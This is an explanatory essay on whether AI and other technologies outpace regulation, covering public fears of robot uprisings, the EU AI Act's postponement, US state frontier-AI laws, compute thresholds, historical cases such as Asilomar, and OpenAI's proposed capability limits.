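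*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. The survey described the uprising with the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which a person could agree with without expecting any computer to rebel. Of the respondents, 44 percent had come across this idea, 45 percent were concerned about it, and 30 percent thought it likely to come true, while 16 percent thought it unlikely.

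The same survey found that 62 percent of people felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some gave purely determinist explanations, such as that advances will keep happening whether or not they are harmful. Others said that nobody would ask them. The survey offers little evidence that films are to blame for this fatalism, which had no relation to which of the eight ideas people had heard of. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and none of those named *Westworld*.

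The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of science fiction more directly, in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarized for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. Young and Carpenter varied whether the questions used that label. To find out whether a reminder of science fiction would change people's answers, they also varied when they asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about the weapons, and the other half got it afterwards.

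Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder further increased opposition among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons for reasons other than science fiction, which few respondents mentioned when explaining their views. Carpenter had argued more bluntly in an earlier piece that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary.

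The weapons expert Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), takes nearly the opposite view. He is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate about autonomous weapons, and wonders whether people would fear the weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Young and Carpenter's experiment can't fully test this idea, because it measures the effect of reminding people of films, and nearly all Americans have grown up with killer robots on screen. If those films had already made everybody more fearful, another reminder might have no further effect. A proper test would require people who had never heard of the Terminator.

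The experiment counts against the simpler claim that campaigners can frighten the public with a phrase. The finding about devoted viewers is harder to interpret because people choose their own films, and someone who already worries about machines may enjoy watching them go wrong. A taste for science fiction also doesn't make people hostile to technology in general. For instance, American viewers of the genre are more likely than other people to support research into uploading human minds to computers.

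Appel and his co-authors found that people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly than people who watched a different film. Stories may make a new technology familiar as well as frightening. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could affect it.

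The more recent studies concern arguments and slogans rather than fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, and none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, the shift was larger than the one Young and Carpenter found after reminding people of Hollywood fiction.

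A vivid danger may also fail to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

### Do robot revolts distract from likelier harms?

Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook algorithmic bias, in which software treats some groups unfairly. A gunslinger shooting a tourist is much easier to film than a program that turns down too many loan applications from one part of a city, and the people the program harms may never find out.

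The objection is reasonable, but the surveys give it only limited support. In Britain, more people were concerned about becoming over-reliant on machines that replace humans at work and in relationships (51 percent) than about computers becoming more powerful than people (45 percent). The American message test supports the same conclusion. Fear of killer robots has clearly not displaced more ordinary concerns, though some distraction is possible, since neither survey asked whether people would have worried more about bias if they had seen fewer films.

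Fiction may have more influence on specialists. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler says that dystopian stories directly influence AI researchers and their work. Kanta Dihal adds that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device. The reference doesn't show that the laws changed any of the Navy's decisions. But a small effect on the people who design or buy a technology could matter more than a large effect on cinema audiences.

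Another problem with the objection is that a story about killer robots can teach people about other dangers. In *Westworld*, a company learns that its equipment is failing and decides at a meeting to keep its customers inside because closing would look bad. The same thing could happen at a fairground or a chemical plant. The film distracts from that kind of harm only if viewers remember the Gunslinger and forget the meeting, as Crichton complained most of them did.

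## Is AI outpacing the governments that regulate it?

Unlike Delos, which had no regulator, AI companies have several, and many people think these regulators are falling behind. The usual reason, given by Bengio and colleagues, is that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, give an idea of how fast AI is improving. The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1 percent. By September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable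 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave a figure of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table lists these scores alongside the main European and American measures.

| Date | AI | Law |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| October 2023 | | President Biden orders developers to report very large training runs |
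| August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | | The AI Act's first bans take effect |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| March 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score: under 1% | |
| July 2026 | | The EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties; Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| September 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score: 62.7% | |
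| November 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score: 79% | |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
| December 2027 | | The first of the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect |
| August 2028 | | The remaining high-risk duties take effect |

These scores come from the foundation's standard setup, and a different setup can change them a lot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, the software that runs a model during the test. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, 100 percent with an adapted one. The foundation also designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for the AI available at the time, which partly explains the low starting score. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent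 to 79 percent in eight months is very fast.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. In that study, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time has doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, task length grew nearly 50-fold in the 39 months between the proposal of the European Union's AI Act and its entry into force. Doubling every two years, as the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly has, would have produced about a threefold increase over the same period.

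### Is AI progress speeding up?

Those figures show a large gap. Whether it is also widening depends partly on whether AI progress is accelerating. Progress could accelerate because AI systems, unusually for a technology, can help build their successors. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would soon be repeated in two years. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among people with strong general forecasting records. Tripling the pace would cube the growth during any legal proceeding, so something that would have grown eightfold over six years would instead grow 512-fold.

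In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

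But a few weeks later, in an interview that The News International covered on November 29, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, since AI can do a lot of the work on a new model without making the overall trend steeper. AI's help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as larger research teams did for chips. The October figures are better evidence about acceleration because they include a measured trend. But they describe one company, which designed the index, and they can't rule out a speed-up since then.

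### Europe's law and its postponement

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while they were still negotiating the bill. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight bans took effect in February 2025.

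The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date is more than seven years after the original proposal.

The official reasons for this delay have little to do with the speed of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and to national governments that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Under the original dates, companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready. These administrative failures could also have delayed a law about a technology that changes slowly, such as lifts.

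The postponement passed quickly. The European Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That took about eight months, compared with 39 for the AI Act. The two laws differ greatly in size, but the EU can legislate in less than a year when enough people want the result.

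The same law added a ninth ban, which took effect this December, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Europe delayed only part of its AI law. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply throughout, and most of the transparency duties began on schedule in August 2026.

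The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU only bought itself time by postponing duties under the AI Act. She mainly objects that the Act regulates too much and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic, so starting the duties on time would have done little to satisfy her. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, connects the changes to a growing political debate over balancing innovation and competitiveness against public protection. Seen that way, the postponement was partly a decision about how much protection to give up for growth, on which Europeans disagree.

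Delay also has a lasting effect. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design. Each extra month allows more systems to qualify for this exemption. The exemption also gives a company that fears the cost of compliance a reason to release a product early and then leave it unchanged.

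The law is also very late if the delay is measured from when people learned of the harm, which was well before ChatGPT was released. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down applications from women. The AI Act's duties on hiring software will take effect nine years after that report. European discrimination law already covered employers, but it didn't require anyone to test the software before using it.

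### American states move first

The United States adopted a federal rule on AI early and then dropped it. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with very large amounts of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short a time for the technology to outpace it.

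California has also shown that it can regulate AI quickly but sometimes chooses not to. Its legislature passed a fairly strict bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, less than nine months after a senator introduced it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

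New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits don't begin until 2028.

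These laws came quickly compared with those on car safety or workers' compensation. But they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none makes a developer get permission before releasing a model. Three large states have kept up if disclosure is enough, but not if keeping up requires a regulator with the power to stop a release, which no state has yet.

Members of Congress have proposed such a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create one in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies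 and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

None of the three bills is law, and the current Congress has until January 3, 2027 to pass them. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, until mid-2028. If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would by then be about six times what it is today.

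### How a rule about computing power goes out of date

A law can also be passed in time but become outdated as the technology changes. Rules based on how much computing was used to train a model are particularly at risk.

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data. People then run the finished model to get answers, which engineers call inference. Engineers measure the computing in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26, and so does SB 53. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European threshold, Biden's order and an emerging British code, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to the computing used for inference.

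This was a sensible choice at first. Bengio and colleagues explain that for about a decade most improvement in AI came from bigger training runs. Only a few companies could afford the biggest runs, and a developer could work out a run's size before anyone used the model. More recently, developers have also improved results by letting a finished model work longer, either writing out its reasoning step by step or attempting a problem many times.

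Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10^24 in all, which is just below the European threshold. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations.

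Now suppose a user lets the model write 50,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 100 attempts at the problem. This takes about 10^18 operations, ten thousand times as many as the short answer. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The training total is still 9 × 10^24 operations, so the model's legal position hasn't changed.

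The example works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much harder for a business plan. The model must also have a reasonable chance of success on each attempt. If the chance were one in a million, a hundred attempts would raise it to only one in ten thousand. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly says that many methods of the time reached a plateau, so a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might have been unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference computing.

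Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more computation during use. These figures are illustrative, but a reduction of that size would take a model from well above the European threshold to well below it.

Training has become more efficient too. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At a factor of three, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 10^24 two years later. Developers can also cheaply give a small model some of a more powerful model's abilities by training it on that model's answers.

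The leading companies' largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so the rule still covers the models that legislators worried about most. But it increasingly misses smaller models that can do what the leading ones could do a few years ago. In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule is clear but may cover the wrong things. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, yet the law he signed a year later still defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it.

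*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives four reasons why adding a limit on inference would be insufficient for advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Researchers know much less about how inference computing affects ability than about how training computing does. Several parties can split the computing between them. It is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins, because a system can store its results and use them later. Some agents also keep learning while they work, which blurs the line between training and use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have specially prepared to benefit from long reasoning. This would be easier to apply than a limit on inference, because a regulator could check it before the model's release.

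Unlike the Delaney Clause, the AI Act at least provides a way to correct its rules. The European Commission can change the computing threshold without a new statute, and it can apply the extra duties to a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold may be going out of date, but it will do serious harm only if the Commission notices and fails to act.

### What a timeline leaves out

Test scores, like transistor counts, don't measure how fast legal problems are growing. Those problems arise only once people start using a model, and adoption often takes longer than improving the scores. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years of regulatory approval, hospital preparation and staff training before they are widely used. In medicine, as with American drones, the main effect of slow procedures is to delay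 the technology.

Programmers, by contrast, widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, and nobody needed a license. Some harms don't depend on wide adoption. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. A few skilled attackers can do a lot of damage, and they don't wait for approval. The gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it is therefore reassuring about hospitals but not about cyberattacks.

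Regulators can sometimes act quickly on AI by using existing laws, without waiting for AI-specific legislation. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

Existing law has limits, though. Victims can sue AI companies under ordinary negligence and contract law, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. One company may train a model, another build a product with it, and a third use that product. Each can blame the others, and the victim usually can't see the records that would show who was responsible. The European Commission says existing law gives some protection but not enough. It has an interest in saying so because it proposed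 the AI Act, but victims do have trouble proving their cases.

New laws can also come quickly. China published draft rules on public generative AI services in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Its government didn't have to win over an opposition party or wait for debate in a free press. European legislators did, and they spent some of their 39 months on the AI Act on consultation that most people in a democracy would want to keep.

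### Competition as a reason for delay

Competition can speed up AI development while delaying regulation. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer who delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. A law that bound both developers could remove this risk, but governments also compete with each other. Many see AI as economically and strategically important, so they hesitate to slow their own companies if they think other countries won't do the same.

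Companies can encourage this hesitation. A developer that says regulation would let a foreign rival win may be right, but it would have a reason to say so even if it were wrong.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts from many countries estimated the chance that each of 24 risks from AI would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and give their reasons, then see what the others wrote and can change their answers in the next round.

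The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments continued as they were. Two risks tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, and competition that leads developers or governments to rush out unsafe systems. The experts gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 21.6 percent.

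The experts also considered a future in which people adopt practical safeguards. In that case, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, and competition was not among them. The experts evidently don't think the race is unstoppable, since they expect these safeguards to make it considerably less dangerous.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, but that is hardly comparable to a million deaths. An expert who expected one enormous financial loss could have given the same answer as one who expected a mass killing. The comparison between the two futures is more useful than either set of numbers, because the same people used the same scale for both.

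### Do experts think governments can keep up?

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked whether governments were keeping pace, which Saeri and colleagues didn't. *Governing rapid technological change* was a smaller study, of European AI governance. They used a policy Delphi, a version of the method that maps disagreements instead of pushing experts towards a consensus. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

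In the first round, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86 percent called it undesirable or very undesirable.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Only about 22 people answered, so 81 percent is roughly 18 people, and only two worked in industry. People who accept an invitation to discuss the future of AI regulation probably worry about it more than most. The second round consisted mainly of new questions, so nobody had to reconsider this answer after reading the others' arguments. One participant objected that regulation doesn't always lag, because its purpose is to set out values that new technologies have to meet.

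In the second round, the researchers asked the experts what mattered most for keeping the AI Act useful as technology changed. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 84 percent calling it important. Powers to update the rules without passing a new law came second, with 78 percent. Fewer experts valued the features that lawyers often recommend for this purpose. Sixty-one percent thought it important to define AI without reference to a particular technology, and half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

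Several participants thought Europe's privacy law already gave regulators grounds to act against ChatGPT, and complained that regulators had mostly failed to use it, though Italy's order was an exception. Eighty percent of participants also disagreed that the EU should keep relying on the industry to regulate itself. One pointed out that developers in Britain had promised the government early access to their models for testing and had not provided it.

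The EU's postponement two years later supported the experts' emphasis on enforcement. Legislators had finished the rules for high-risk AI long before the standards and authorities those rules depended on were ready.

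## What could close the gap, and should it be closed?

If technology changes faster than the rules for it, people can try to make rules faster, try to slow down the technology, or leave the gap open because they think it does little harm or even some good. Governments, scientists and companies have tried all of these, so there is a record to judge them by.

### Rules that are easier to change

Legislators can write a broad principle instead of a detailed rule, then leave agencies and courts to decide how it applies to each new product. For example, American law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938 without listing them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and took the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued the company for careless security,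 and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it could do so under the 1938 ban, without a new law from Congress.

A rule broad enough to cover new inventions may be too vague for anyone to follow, a trade-off that Bennett Moses described with her example of car brakes. The FTC also ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory whose patient records had leaked onto a file-sharing network, to set up a "reasonable" security program. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order because it didn't tell the company what to do.

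A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It could have helped with the Delaney Clause, which lasted 38 years partly because nobody had to reconsider it. But legislators can renew a law without much thought. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from writing most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, so that the industry could gain experience first. Congress extended the bar repeatedly, and in 2024 moved the end date to 2028. Few passengers had flown by the original deadline, so there was little experience to learn from. A clause that expired after a set number of flights might have worked better.

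In a regulatory sandbox, a few companies test products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016 for financial technology. Each company agrees with the authority on how many customers it will serve, how long the test will last and how it will protect people if something goes wrong. The authority accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first year. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox than companies that had not entered.

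That shows investors liked the sandbox, but not that customers were safer or that the rules improved. A regulator that works closely with a company and wants its own program to look successful may also become too sympathetic to the company. A small test can reveal a faulty payment system but not a harm that appears only when millions of people use a product.

Sunset clauses and sandboxes are examples of adaptive regulation, in which officials plan from the start to revise a rule. This is harder than it sounds because making one rule flexible can break other rules that depend on it. In Marchant's ozone example, the ozone limit was adaptive, but the statute Congress had built on it was not.

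### Governing without a statute

Soft law consists of standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but that governments can't directly enforce. No legislature has to pass it, and the experts who write it can revise it at their next meeting. It can also apply in several countries at once, which a statute rarely does.

In January 2008 the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanoscale materials they made, which have particles so small that they may behave differently from the same substance in larger form. The program was meant to be quicker than writing a rule, but only about thirty companies responded. A year later, the agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had gone unreported. Companies with the most worrying products presumably had less reason to volunteer than others. The EPA eventually issued a rule anyway, making reporting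 compulsory in 2017.

Soft law works better when someone other than the government can punish those who ignore it. For example, engineers, insurers and others wrote the American wiring code of 1897, and an insurer could refuse to cover a building that didn't follow it. By the time many cities made the code law, electricians already knew how to comply.

Wallach and Marchant proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each emerging technology to manage this mixture of hard and soft law. Each committee would track the research, the existing rules and the voluntary codes, look for gaps and overlaps, and bring together the people who could fix them. Wallach compared the job to conducting an orchestra. The committees would make no rules themselves, so in principle they could move quickly and offend few people.

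A coordinating committee's lack of power is also its main weakness. The Office of Technology Assessment had the same problem, and a committee would depend even more on goodwill. Musicians follow a conductor because they want to play the same piece, but two firms that each gain by rushing a product to market do not share the aims of a committee that asks them to wait.

### Thinking ahead in the laboratory

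Anticipatory governance, an approach associated with David Guston of Arizona State University, starts while a technology is still in the laboratory. Scientists, social scientists and members of the public imagine several ways the technology might develop and consider what they would do in each case. They don't try to predict which one will happen, so the approach partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma. The drawback is that they spend a lot of time discussing developments that never happen.

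In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described a closely related approach, responsible innovation, as having four parts. Anticipation means asking what a technology might lead to, and inclusion means consulting people other than experts. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and motives. Responsiveness means changing course based on what the other three reveal, and without it they would have no practical effect.

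A British project called SPICE became a test of whether funders and researchers would change their plans after a review. In 2011 its researchers planned to pump water up a one-kilometer hose held aloft by a balloon. The water was harmless, but the project was investigating whether particles sprayed much higher in the atmosphere could reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The project's public funders required an independent panel to review the flight first. The panel was satisfied that the flight was safe and legal, but wanted the team to do more to explain the project, consider its future uses and find out what the public thought. The funders postponed the flight. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing a patent application related to the equipment and the absence of rules for such experiments. The laboratory and computer work continued.

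The process clearly had some influence, since it held up an experiment that was both legal and safe. Critics could reasonably object to that delay, because the flight would have produced useful knowledge and a decision about cooling the planet was still decades away. The outcome also depended on who was funding the experiment. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing a little sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. Because he was using private money, no panel could stop him. Mexico's government did not announce a ban until the following January.

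### How biologists paused their own research

The most famous deliberate attempt to slow a technology began in 1971, when the biologist Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment. Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a fairly simple way to move genes into bacteria, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to help.

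In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied with it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA should proceed. The biologists disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and some didn't want any rules. Two ideas helped them agree. Scientists could match their precautions to the estimated risk, using an ordinary bench for the safest experiments and sealed rooms for the riskiest. They could also work with weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so an escape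 would matter less. One evening, a lawyer warned them that a laboratory worker who fell ill might sue them. The organizers drafted a statement overnight, and nearly everyone approved it the next morning.

The statement let most of the research resume under these precautions and kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned it into detailed guidelines for the research it funded. The agency began to relax them within a few years because the work had proved less dangerous than many had feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

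This was a good decision given how little was known. The pause delayed most researchers by some months, and officials could loosen the rules as they learned more. But the decision addressed only laboratory safety, as Jasanoff and her colleagues complain.

Asilomar also challenges Marchant less than it may seem to. He thought people were very unlikely to halt a technology with economic or military value, and the biologists paused their work before it had earned anyone much money, when few laboratories were doing it and there were no products to sell. The pause shows that scientists can hold back, but a company with a product to sell is in a different position.

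### Woodhouse's case for a slower pace

Edward Woodhouse, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wants societies to be able to slow innovation in general. In 2016 he argued that people learn to manage complicated technologies mainly by trial and error, and that this gets much harder when change is rapid. Problems take time to appear. Someone has to pay for collecting the evidence and explain it to the people affected, who need somewhere to negotiate with whoever is in charge.

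Asbestos workers took about twenty years to develop lung cancer. If the use of such a material doubled every five years, 16 times as many people would be using it by the time the first users fell ill. If it doubled every two years, about 1,000 times as many would. Faster lawmaking wouldn't reveal the harm any sooner, although better laboratory tests might. This delay is a stronger argument for slowing down new technology than the usual complaint that legislatures are too slow.

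Rapid innovation also leaves regulators less time to review each new product. Woodhouse writes that manufacturers proposed several thousand new chemicals to the EPA each year, so the agency's small staff could spend only weeks or months reviewing each one instead of several person-years.

He dislikes the word "we" in this debate because most people never innovate. He says a small number of companies, investors and military agencies do most of the innovating and treat everyone else mainly as customers. His proposal is therefore more practical than it first appears, because changing this small group's incentives could change the pace of innovation. American taxpayers were spending about $150 billion a year on research and development, more than half of it military, and Congress could slow many fields by cutting that spending.

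Woodhouse suggests, as a thought experiment, letting companies deduct the cost of an innovation from their taxes only if somebody has certified it as a high social priority. Companies could still develop anything else, but their investors would carry the whole risk. He thinks this might cut the number of innovations each year by half or more, leaving more attention for the rest.

Woodhouse admits this is outlandish by current standards. It also fits badly with his own argument. If people can only find out by trial and error which technologies are worth having, no official can certify the best ones beforehand. An official in 1925 might well have certified leaded petrol, which made engines more efficient. Large companies would be better at obtaining certificates than unknown inventors. Some of the lost innovations would also be replacements for harmful products already in use.

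Medicines, which Woodhouse also mentions, are a better model. Governments make companies test a new drug for years before they can sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept requesting more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been taking since 1957. While the manufacturer was trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Testing delays hurt patients who would have benefited from a good drug sooner, and these patients are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad one, but most people accept the tradeoff. Unlike Woodhouse's tax scheme, drug testing evaluates whether a product is safe and works, not whether society needs it.

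### A limit on how capable AI can become

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on a technology of great commercial and military value. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

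This is a change of emphasis. *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier essay by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and called it "inherently part of the technological path we are on". That is close to technological determinism. OpenAI still wants to build more capable AI, so its new position is not a complete reversal. But a promise never to build something unless people can control it makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

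Limits need a measure, and OpenAI favors perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, which developers train it to do in a first stage called pretraining. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. Taking −log₂ of each gives 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average, 2, is called the loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 2² = 4. The model is in effect as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor that developers agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

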